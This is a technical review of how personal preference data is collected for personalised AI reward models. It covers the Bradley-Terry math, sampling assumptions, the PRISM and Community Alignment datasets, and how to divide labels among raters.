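# Collecting personal preference data for training personalised AI models: sampling, specificity and contradictory preferences

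## What personal preference data is and what its collectors assume

Personal preference data records what particular people like in an AI model's answers. Developers collect it so that a model can tailor its answers to one person, whereas ordinary training aims for answers that suit most people. The data usually consists of comparisons, in which someone reads two or more answers to the same prompt (the request given to the model) and picks the one they like best. Some datasets also include scores out of 100 or thumbs-up ratings, but most training uses comparisons.

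Collectors of personal preference data must decide whom to ask, which responses to show them and how specific to make the questions. They can't ask everything, so each decision rests on an assumption about preferences, for example that they last or that people who share some tastes will share others.

### How a choice trains a model

The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues text. They then collect preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

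Lambert illustrates style with a user who writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response bluntly tells them to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer, acknowledging that this is stressful and suggesting a single practice run and picking the one or two points that the audience should remember. A rater, meaning a person whose answers go into the training data, chooses between these two responses, which are called the candidate set. The dataset then gains a line with the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Collectors often also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes scales of five or eight steps that run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, though developers commonly reduce these to "chosen"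 and "rejected" before training.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, so that it puts out one number instead of text. Call that number r. Raters supply choices and never supply r, so developers need a rule that links the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. When the scores are equal, it gives 50%. If the warm response scores 1 point higher than the blunt one, the formula predicts that the rater will choose it 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with a gap of 2 points and 95% with a gap of 3.

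Training applies the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each comparison, the training program uses the reward model's current scores to calculate the probability of the choice the rater made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The program then slightly adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

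Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so only the differences between scores matter, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. A comparison is just as relative, because it records that the rater preferred one response to the others shown, and all of the responses may have been poor.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements and training can exploit its mistakes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, gives the ideal result as a formula: the new probability of a response is its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that all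 the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write the warm response and the blunt one, and the warm one scores 1 point higher. Ignoring all other responses, the trained model writes the warm one 73% of the time if β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β = 0.1. Because a modest difference in score can make one response nearly certain, it matters a good deal whose preferences the score reflects.

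Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons but still uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Adding the person to the record

The standard training objective doesn't include the rater's identity, so it yields one score, r(prompt, response), for everybody. If one rater would choose the warm response 88% of the time and another only 12% of the time, the pooled figure is 50%, and a reward model that fits it will score the two responses equally even though each rater has a clear preference. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with raters who score responses from 0 to 100, likewise criticises pooling for fitting an average rater who matches no actual rater.

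Personal preference data must also identify the person who made each choice. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses records that hold the prompt, the two responses, the choice and the rater's identity. The score becomes r(person, prompt, response), and the Bradley-Terry formula applies unchanged to each person. The warm response can now score 1 point higher than the other for one rater and 2 points lower for another, and neither preference counts as noise.

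A stable identity also helps correct for differences in how people use a scale of 0 to 100. The method in *PEBS* makes this correction for each rater, so the collector must know which scores came from the same person. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers a mild form of variation in which all raters have the same underlying ranking but differ in how closely their choices follow it. The formula multiplies the gap between two responses' scores by a number specific to the rater. If the better response leads by 2 points, a rater with a multiplier of 1 picks it 88% of the time and a rater with a multiplier of 0.5 picks it 73% of the time.

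That still treats everyone as having the same taste. Training a separate model for each person lets tastes differ but takes far more data, typically thousands of data points per user according to Shenfeld and colleagues, who also note the cost of training and maintaining all those models. Many methods therefore personalise only the score and apply it when the model answers. In the simplest version, the model drafts several responses and the user sees the one that scores highest for them.

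### Cold start, on-policy data and specificity

A system faces a cold start when it has to personalise for someone it has little or no information about, usually a new user who gave no training data. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) treats the problem as one of choosing a few questions well and inferring the rest of the person's preferences from the answers.

Preference data is on-policy when people judge responses from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the most recent version of the model, but Lambert uses it more loosely for data from the current family of models. Developers generally believe on-policy data works best because models differ in writing style, though Lambert acknowledges that the evidence for this is not well documented.

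Specificity is how narrowly a preference record is tied to a criterion, a task and a situation. The question "Which response is more helpful?" is loose because, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The questioning method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* is more specific, using about 400 criteria across four domains.

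### Six assumptions behind the sampling

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) gives a numbered list of many of the beliefs behind RLHF, and separates those that theorists state from those that practitioners act on without stating. Six of these beliefs directly affect what a collector of personal preference data samples.

| Assumption | What collectors then sample | What they can leave out |
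|---|---|---|
| The person has a preference about the pair shown | A choice on every pair | A "no opinion" option |
| The preference is stable | Each pair once | The same pair again weeks later |
| One score ranks all responses | Some of the possible pairs | Full rankings |
| People resemble one another | A few answers from each of many people | Thousands of answers per person |
| The candidate set contains what the person would want | Responses that models already produce | Answers that the person writes or describes |
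| A preference carries over to other tasks | A limited set of prompts | Separate questions for each task |

Lambert and colleagues begin their list of assumptions with the most basic one, that human preferences and goals exist. Ghafouri and colleagues state the version that matters for data collection, which is that each person has a preference about a given response and that the rating task captures it. Interfaces often build in this assumption. An eight-step scale has no midpoint, so an indifferent rater must still lean to one side, and the dataset records that lean like any other choice. Some interfaces do allow indifference, such as Arena, a public site where people compare responses from anonymous models and can declare a tie.

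If a person's preferences are stable, repeating a question mostly wastes money, and the budget is better spent on a new pair or a new person. Lambert and colleagues list among the field's unstated premises that shifts in preference over time and context do not make a reward function unsuitable as a training target. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) criticises methods for individual users for still usually treating the target preference as stable enough to describe and optimise. Stability here means that a rater's underlying scores stay fixed, though their answers may vary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater whose scores for two responses differ by 1 will pick the lower-scored one 27% of the time, so a changed answer is not in itself a contradiction. With only one answer to each pair, however, a collector cannot distinguish this random variation from a change of mind. Ghafouri and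 colleagues, who found systematic inconsistency in two existing datasets, ask for items to be repeated across sessions.

Collectors need only pairwise comparisons if a single score ranks all responses. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C. Then A must score higher than C, so the collector doesn't need to ask about that pair. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts how strong that preference is. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the rater should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Twelve responses make 66 possible pairs, but a well-spread sample of those pairs can place all twelve on one scale. Raheja and Pochhi name transitivity, the property that lets preferences be chained this way, as one of the model's two key assumptions. The other is that only differences between scores matter. They also report that when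 different kinds of rater contribute to the data, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden mixture of tastes, so the collector needs rankings of three or more responses.

The frankest statement of the assumption comes from a paper about groups. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study Condorcet cycles, in which a majority prefers the first response to the second, a majority prefers the second to the third, and a majority prefers the third to the first. Three equal camps are enough to produce one. If the first camp ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, the second camp 2, 3, 1 and the third camp 3, 1, 2, each of those majorities is two-thirds, and no set of scores can reproduce them all, since each response would have to score above the next one round the circle. Under the two models of voting that Liu and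 colleagues examine, such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Yet they rule the same thing out for one person at the very start. "Individuals cannot have cyclic preferences," they write, and the reason they give is practical: otherwise it would be impossible to align a model with a single individual, let alone a group. They present this as a standard assumption in the social-science study of preferences, and remark later that real people are typically less than perfectly rational. (Other researchers keep a person's conflicting wishes apart, as several objectives.)

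Personalisation on a small budget depends on people's tastes having something in common. Shenfeld and colleagues explicitly assume that user preferences lie in a low-dimensional space, which means that a short list of shared features accounts for most of the differences between people. Each user has one weight per feature, and a response's score is the weighted sum of its features. Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, and the warm response to the panicking speaker beats the blunt one by 1 on warmth and loses by 1 on brevity. A user with weights of 2 for warmth and 1 for brevity has a score gap of 2 − 1 = 1 and will choose the warm response 73% of the time. A user with weights of 0.5 and 2.5 has a gap of −2 and will choose the blunt one 88% of the time. In the real method, the program works out the features from all the raters' choices together, without anyone naming them beforehand.

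A good dataset therefore needs several people to answer the same prompts, so that the program can identify how their preferences differ, but it needs far fewer answers from each person. The features are already learned before a new user arrives, so only that user's weights need to be estimated, which Shenfeld and colleagues do from 10 to 20 questions. Other work builds on the same idea. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses shared features and a set of non-negative weights for each rater. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also uses shared features, and separates the preferences common to the population from those specific to individuals. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from a population of human types, each with its own reward function, and the model infers a new person's function from a few examples.

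A rater can choose only from the responses on the screen. When collectors use whatever a model writes, they assume that the candidates include something close to what the rater would want, or at least differ in the respects the rater cares about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines how very similar candidates make it hard for a training method to learn how people's preferences differ. For the opening turn of each conversation in that project's dataset, the researchers had a model produce three deliberately varied responses and added a fourth from Llama, Meta's language model, at its default setting. The assumption matters most for methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Raheja and Pochhi explain that a good response missing from such a dataset provides no training signal, whereas a model that generates new responses during training may still produce it.

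The last assumption is that a person's answers to one set of questions show what they will want from later requests, even when the tasks differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a typical set-up that splits each user's comparisons in two, infers the person's taste from one part and computes personal scores for the other. The two parts need not concern the same kind of task. Similarly, Shenfeld and colleagues give each user weights that do not vary with the prompt, so someone who wants warmth before a presentation gets the same weight on warmth when asking for a bug fix. The features depend on the prompt, so warmth can look different in the two settings, but its importance to the person does not change. Shenfeld and colleagues motivate their work with one user who wants a professional assistant and another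 who wants a virtual friend. A single person may want both in one day, and a collector who expects that to matter has to ask more questions and make them more specific.

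## Whom to ask and how many answers each should give: the PRISM dataset

Much later work on personal preference data uses PRISM, a public dataset that links every rating of a model's answer to a profile of the person who gave it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They surveyed 1,500 people, of whom 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The conversations produced 68,371 scored responses, or about 49 per person.

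The PRISM researchers could have spent the same money on asking fewer people for more scores each, or more people for fewer scores each. Theoretical work published after PRISM supports the second option so strongly that, taken literally, it implies asking each person only one question.

### Building PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In the UK and the US, they recruited samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific's other members live mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places. The participants lived in 38 countries and came from 75, but they still skewed White, Western and educated. They took 70 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or about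 £10.50 each.

Participants began with a survey in which they gave their demographic details, described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. They also marked on a sliding scale how far they agreed that a model should have certain qualities. Most people wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average scores for these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more on whether a model should reflect their own values, for which the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

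The researchers then asked each person for six conversations, two of each of three kinds. In an unguided conversation, people could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In a controversy-guided one, they raised something people in their community or country would disagree about. The dataset has 3,113 unguided conversations, 2,460 about values and 2,438 about controversies.

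Participants opened each conversation with a prompt they wrote themselves, and up to four models answered it. They rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface saved the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two versions of each later answer for the participant to rate. Kirk and colleagues instructed all the models to keep to 50 words, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

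Unlike a comparison, a slider shows when all the responses are poor. Researchers can also turn scores into rankings, but not the reverse. However, scores are noisier, because placing a slider takes more thought than picking a favourite, and one person's 70 may be another's 85.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The two sets of ratings mostly agreed, but they correlated only weakly with participants' survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation. A collector who replaced the conversations with a cheap questionnaire would have obtained rather different data.

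### Who chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They imagined a small group picking one model for a whole population, based on the group's own average ratings. They drew many groups at random from the UK and US samples. Some were representative groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and others were made up of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each pick, they measured the population's welfare by the average rating it gave the model and, separately, by how often people scored the model highest when it was among the opening responses.

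Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 drawn from the whole US sample also did better than groups of 100 men. Groups of 100 white people picked slightly better models for the population overall than representative groups of the same size did, but these models were worse for non-white people, so a population average can hide a loss to a minority.

Even the most popular model in the US was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it, compared with roughly 25% if they had picked at random among four responses. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model shouldn't be expected to satisfy a whole population. But the 45% figure is weaker evidence of differing tastes than it looks, because people with identical tastes could produce a similar one. Suppose everyone has the same taste and the best response scores 1 point above three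 equal rivals. If the Bradley-Terry model is extended to four options, so that each is chosen in proportion to e raised to its score, people choose the best response only e/(e + 3), or 48%, of the time.

Differences between groups are more informative. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also ranked the leading models quite differently, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

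### When people choose their own prompts

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and the models answered them live, so two people almost never rated the same text. That makes it hard to separate a person's taste from the topic they chose. Suppose one participant asks how to get over a breakup and prefers the warm response, while another asks for a pancake recipe and prefers the brief one. Their tastes may differ, or both may prefer warm responses about breakups and brief recipes.

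Kirk and colleagues give an example: if men asked about aliens more often than other people did, and GPT-4 happened to be poor at answering those questions, men would appear to dislike GPT-4. To see how far topics depended on the person, the researchers used a program to sort the opening prompts by meaning. It placed 70% of them in 22 topics and left the rest unsorted. They then tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region predicted the topic after accounting for the kind of conversation. About 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For instance, women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel.

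The overlap between groups was still large. Among small clusters of nearly identical prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random draws would be. One cluster, on whether God exists, included prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's preferences also differed within such clusters, which suggests that topic doesn't explain all of the variation. But even within a cluster, each person rated a different set of responses.

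When participants choose what to talk about, the data covers what people actually want to discuss, which a fixed list of prompts may miss. However, fewer people judge the same pair of responses, and methods that learn shared features of taste work best when several people do. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless tested their method on PRISM.

### Dividing a fixed number of labels

A collector who can afford 10,000 labels, where a label is one person's choice between two responses, has to decide how many people to ask and how many labels to collect from each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived a formula relevant to this choice in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025).

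The formula concerns a reward model's loss, which is the penalty for giving a low probability to the choice that a rater made. Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Let L_S be the model's average loss on the labels collected and L_D its average loss over the whole population of people, prompts and responses. Developers can measure L_S but care about L_D. If m raters give n labels each, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

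|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The right-hand side is the bound, the largest gap to expect between the two averages. Requiring more certainty, with a smaller δ, increases the bound, but only slowly because of the logarithm.

W is the variation within a rater, or how much the loss changes from one label to the next for the same person, averaged over people. More labels per person average this out, so the formula divides W by n. B is the variation between raters, or how much the average loss differs from one person to another. The formula doesn't divide B by n because more answers from the same person give no information about anyone else, so only a larger m reduces its effect.

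In the proof, Barreto and colleagues first average each rater's losses into a single number, because labels from one person are not independent. This gives m independent numbers, each with a variance of W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality then bounds how far their average is likely to be from the population average.

For a worked example, take δ = 0.05, so that g is about 3.69, and let W = 0.05 and B = 0.02. The collector's 10,000 labels could be divided in these ways:

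| Raters (m) | Labels each (n) | W/n + B | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0205 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

Asking 10,000 people once each makes each rater's contribution noisier, but the larger number of raters more than compensates. With 100 raters, even an unlimited number of labels from each would lower the bound only from 0.0531 to 0.0526.

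When m is large, the bound is close to √(2g(W + nB)/k), where k is the total number of labels. With k fixed, each additional label per rater adds a B under the square root and makes the bound worse. Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest using a different rater for each label, though they acknowledge that this isn't always feasible.

B measures how much the model's accuracy varies between people, not how much their tastes vary. A model that predicts the same score for everyone may be accurate for the majority and inaccurate for a minority, which makes B large. A personalised model that predicts both groups equally well has a B of zero, even if the groups disagree completely. Good personalisation can therefore weaken the case for recruiting more people, although a developer rarely knows B before collecting the data.

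### Why one label per person is too few

The bound limits the error in estimating a model's average loss, but a precise estimate doesn't make the model better. In particular, one label isn't enough to determine a person's weights. If someone chooses the warm response to the panicking speaker over the blunt one, that is some evidence that they value warmth more than brevity, but it doesn't show by how much, and the choice may have been unusual for them.

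Barreto and colleagues' own method needs more than one label from each new user. Their reward-feature model has the same form as the one Shenfeld and colleagues developed at about the same time, so adapting it to a new user requires estimating only that user's weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and works with little data.

To apply their theory to a model that adapts, Barreto and colleagues treat the adaptation as part of the model. Before measuring the loss on each person, they collect extra labels from that person and fit the weights. If fitting takes 30 labels, each person must give 31 for the loss to be measured on one, and a budget of 10,000 labels covers only 322 people. With the same values of W and B as before, the bound is 0.044. If each person instead gives 10 labels on top of the 30, the budget covers 250 people and the bound falls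 to 0.033. When each person must first give a fixed number of labels for fitting, measuring the loss on one label each is no longer the best way to divide the budget.

PRISM had to pay each participant to read the instructions and complete a survey before the first rating, and recruitment added to this fixed cost. If each person had given only one rating, PRISM would have spent most of its money on surveys.

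### Testing the reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses, using 60,829 examples for training and 985 for testing. They replaced the human raters with simulated ones to control how much the raters disagreed. They wrote programs to measure 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and each simulated rater either liked or disliked each property. This allows for 2^13, or 8,192, different raters. The reward model, which they built on Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B, was not given the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices.

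The researchers then measured how well the model predicted the choices of 500 users who had supplied no training data. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in the training data, as the theory predicts. When the model could learn at least 32 features, it performed almost as well for very diverse users as for similar ones, and 30 labels were enough to adapt it to a new user.

With 10 labels from each new user, the model predicted that user's choices correctly about 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model did worse, and refitting its last layer to each user barely helped. The refitted model had learned its features from pooled data, so this comparison isolates the value of recording who made each choice. Given the same 10 examples in their prompts, the large language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted no better than chance.

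In a further test, the model picked a response for each user from up to 40 candidates. Users preferred its pick more often than the ordinary reward model's, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

These simulated users fit the method unusually well because their taste is a weighted sum of a few features, it never changes, and they always choose the response that scores higher for them. Real raters may differ in all three ways, so Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. In each round they trained on preferences from all but one of the reward models, then adapted to the remaining one with 50 labels. Their method matched or clearly beat the alternatives in most cases. However, each reward model reflects the pooled judgements of many people, so neither experiment shows how well the method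 predicts an individual person's preferences.

### What pairs cannot reveal

Even an unlimited number of raters may not help if each makes only one choice between two responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) found that rankings of three or more responses solve this problem under certain conditions. Raheja and Pochhi's survey omits these conditions and wrongly credits the finding to Qin and colleagues.

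Their proof for pairs is a short counterexample. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite. The two halves cancel out on every pair, so the population chooses each response 50% of the time. The data would look the same if everyone were indifferent and chose at random.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes a related point about interfaces that collect anonymous choices between two options and force people with no preference to pick one. A split vote may then reflect either real disagreement or a lack of opinion, and a better statistical method can't distinguish the two using the same data.

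Anonymous choices aren't even enough to determine which response has the higher average score, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). Suppose three-quarters of people score response A 1 point above response B, and the remaining quarter score B 4 points above A. B's average is a quarter of a point higher, yet people choose A 55% of the time. A strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one because someone who already chooses B nearly every time has little room to choose it more often.

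A third option can distinguish opposed camps from indifferent people when both groups split evenly between two options. For example, people could choose between a very warm response, a moderately warm one and a blunt one. Suppose each step towards warmth adds 2 points to the score for half the population and subtracts 2 for the other half. If each person names a favourite, 44% will choose the very warm response, 12% the moderate one and 44% the blunt one. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. One favourite per person is enough, without a ranking of all three.

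Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics, where Fox and co-authors proved it in 2012. It assumes infinitely many people, a known list of features and scores that are weighted sums of those features. It also requires the following:

- Each person chooses among at least three responses.
- The responses vary in every feature, and the variation includes small differences as well as large ones.
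- The prompts and responses that a person sees don't depend on that person's tastes.
- Extreme weights are rare enough in the population, which holds for most common distributions, including the normal.

PRISM's opening turns offer up to four responses, so they usually meet the requirement for three. But participants chose their own prompts, and what a person asks about is probably related to what they value. The models' answers also tended to be similar, which limits the variation in features. Showing people more responses therefore doesn't guarantee that a collector can recover the hidden types.

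Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps, using three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user chose once from two or three short phrases about personality. The training method estimated each user's type, trained a separate language model for each type, and repeated both steps. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose for the opposed types, as the theory predicted, from 52% to 58% for one and from 55% to 58% for the other. For the remaining type it fell from 65% to 63%. One choice per person still left a wide gap, since accuracy for the opposed types reached 76% and 77% when the researchers supplied the true types and plenty of data.

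The theorem identifies how tastes are distributed in the population, but personalising a model also requires knowing where a particular person falls in that distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairs are sufficient for this if the person answers enough of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that someone chooses A over B equals the sum of the differences between A's and B's features, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Each pair therefore provides one equation about the person's weights, so two suitably different pairs are enough for two features, and 32 are needed for 32 features.

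In practice a person needs to answer more pairs than that, because each equation uses the probability of a choice, and a single answer shows only which option the person chose. Chidambaram and colleagues regard this method as impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many features. It becomes practical if a short list of shared features is enough, as Barreto and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues assume.

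Even a second answer from the same person helps. Suppose people in one of the two opposed halves choose a warm response over a blunt one 73% of the time, and people in the other half do so 27% of the time. If everyone judges two separate pairs of this kind, people in either half will make the same kind of choice both times in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for people who choose at random. The collector can see this only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person.

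### Sharing labels between raters

A collector can also collect only a few labels from each person and use other people's answers to fill the gaps. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique from recommendation systems, where the same problem arises when most customers have rated only a few products.

Their method first builds a network that links each rater to the responses they judged, with one kind of link for responses they preferred and another for those they rejected. Each rater and each response has a list of numbers that describes it. The method repeatedly updates each rater's numbers using those of the linked responses, and each response's numbers using those of the linked raters. This lets information pass indirectly between raters. If Ana and Ben have judged no response in common but both agree with Chloe, their numbers will become more alike.

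A language model then learns to use these descriptions to score new responses. It has eight small sets of extra parameters, and a rater's description determines which set the model uses, so people with similar tastes tend to share one. The program can handle a new user without further training. It finds existing raters who liked some of the same responses and averages their descriptions, giving more weight to raters whose predicted choices match the new user's answers.

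Choi and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated users and a common pool of 25,993 pairs of responses. They ran one version with two groups of users who had different priorities, where each user judged 8 pairs, and another with four groups, where each user judged 16. With four groups, the method predicted users' choices on new pairs 62.6% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a model that ignored who the user was and 57.2% for the best competing method. It did almost as well for 100 new users, at 61.6%. Accuracy dropped to 56.8% when the program learned each user's description separately instead of using the network, so sharing labels accounts for nearly all of the gain.

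The gain looks smaller with two groups, 63.8% for the method against 61.8% for the model that ignored identity, because the two groups often agreed. The model that ignored identity was right on 75% of the pairs where they agreed and 50% of the pairs where they disagreed, which is no better than guessing. Overall accuracy can therefore be above chance even when a model completely fails to personalise.

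The network was much more accurate than the language model. It predicted 85% to 90% of users' choices on pairs they hadn't judged, as long as the responses were already in the network. Recognising the same qualities in new text was harder. Even separate models trained with full knowledge of the groups and all the labels reached only 61.5% with four groups and 64.5% with two. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the small language model they used.

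The simulation also makes it easier to pool labels across users than it would be with real people. With four groups, every user has exactly the same priorities as about 2,500 others, so the method can draw on about 40,000 labels for each set of priorities. Real people's priorities overlap only partly, and the less they overlap, the more information each person must provide about their own.

Sharing labels between people also depends on them judging the same responses. In the simulation, each pair received about three labels when there were two groups and about six when there were four. In PRISM, nearly every response has a single rater, so the network would split into unconnected parts with one participant in each. A collector who wants to share labels has to give participants at least some of the same prompts and responses.

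## Which responses to show: the Community Alignment dataset

Giving several people the same responses is useful only if the responses differ in ways those people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study mainly by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If the model that generates the responses almost never writes the religious reply, the collector will not find out who wanted it.

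In the weighted-sum model of taste, a feature can affect a choice only if the responses differ on it. If two people have weights of 3 and −3 on religion but otherwise identical weights, they will make the same choices between equally secular responses. Collecting more labels on such responses, or recruiting more raters, won't reveal the difference between them.

Candidate sets that only occasionally include a religious reply are not much better. If a model writes a religious reply 4% of the time and generates four responses independently, at least one will be religious in about 15% of sets (1 − 0.96⁴). The rater's choices in the other 85% don't show whether they like religious replies.

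### What 15,000 people chose

To find out whether people differ in this way on ordinary requests, the researchers used the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 prompts, such as requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast or an explanation of who the Normans were.

Most of the survey covered two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and accept social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour individual autonomy, tolerance and a say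 in decisions.

For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote short answers from different perspectives on one dimension. The researchers then picked three by hand, one from each end of the dimension and one balanced. For example, at the traditional end, an answer about the Normans praises a noble people who brought honour and chivalry to the medieval world, while the answer at the secular-rational end describes how they used military technology and administrative skill to gain power. The fourth option was a default response, which Llama wrote when asked only for a short answer.

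Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts and chose one response to each. The researchers gave a chosen response 1 point if it was secular-rational or reflected self-expression values, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or reflected survival values. They then averaged each person's points on each dimension.

In all five countries, scores clustered around the midpoint, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The countries had similar scores, even though the two dimensions separate them well in the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest that everyday prompts, unlike the survey's questions about God or abortion, don't reveal national differences. A person's country is therefore a poor substitute for asking about their preferences when collecting data.

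However, the main analysis has a large gap because it leaves out every choice of the default response. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive itself, so two of the four responses represented the same pole. When they included these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people remained on the survival side and the traditional versus secular-rational dimension stayed balanced.

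The default's popularity may have more to do with usefulness than with values. When the prompt asks how to change a flat tyre, the default explains how to loosen the nuts, jack up the car and fit the spare. The survival response mentions a step-by-step guide but doesn't give one, and the self-expression response recommends the job as a way to feel closer to the car. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have judged responses on grounds other than the chosen values, and that people might apply different criteria to prompts of their own.

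Leaving out so many choices also makes each person's score less reliable. About 14 of the 20 prompts a participant saw concerned the two dimensions. If an American chose the default for 61% of those, five or six choices would remain, or about three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three other responses would average exactly 0.5 over three choices only 26% of the time, so some of the variation between people is probably due to chance.

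### What 21 models wrote

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including leading models of early 2025 such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered as they would for a user. A judge program based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that the human participants had seen and classified which way it leaned. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

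In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many different models produce much the same output. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values, so the language in which a collector generates candidate responses can affect whose preferences the data can capture.

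The models' scores in English matched only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This cut-off is strict because a person who falls just short on one dimension counts as unmatched, even if they would have liked most of the models' answers. The comparison also exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, which reduces the effect of chance, while a person's score may depend on only a few choices.

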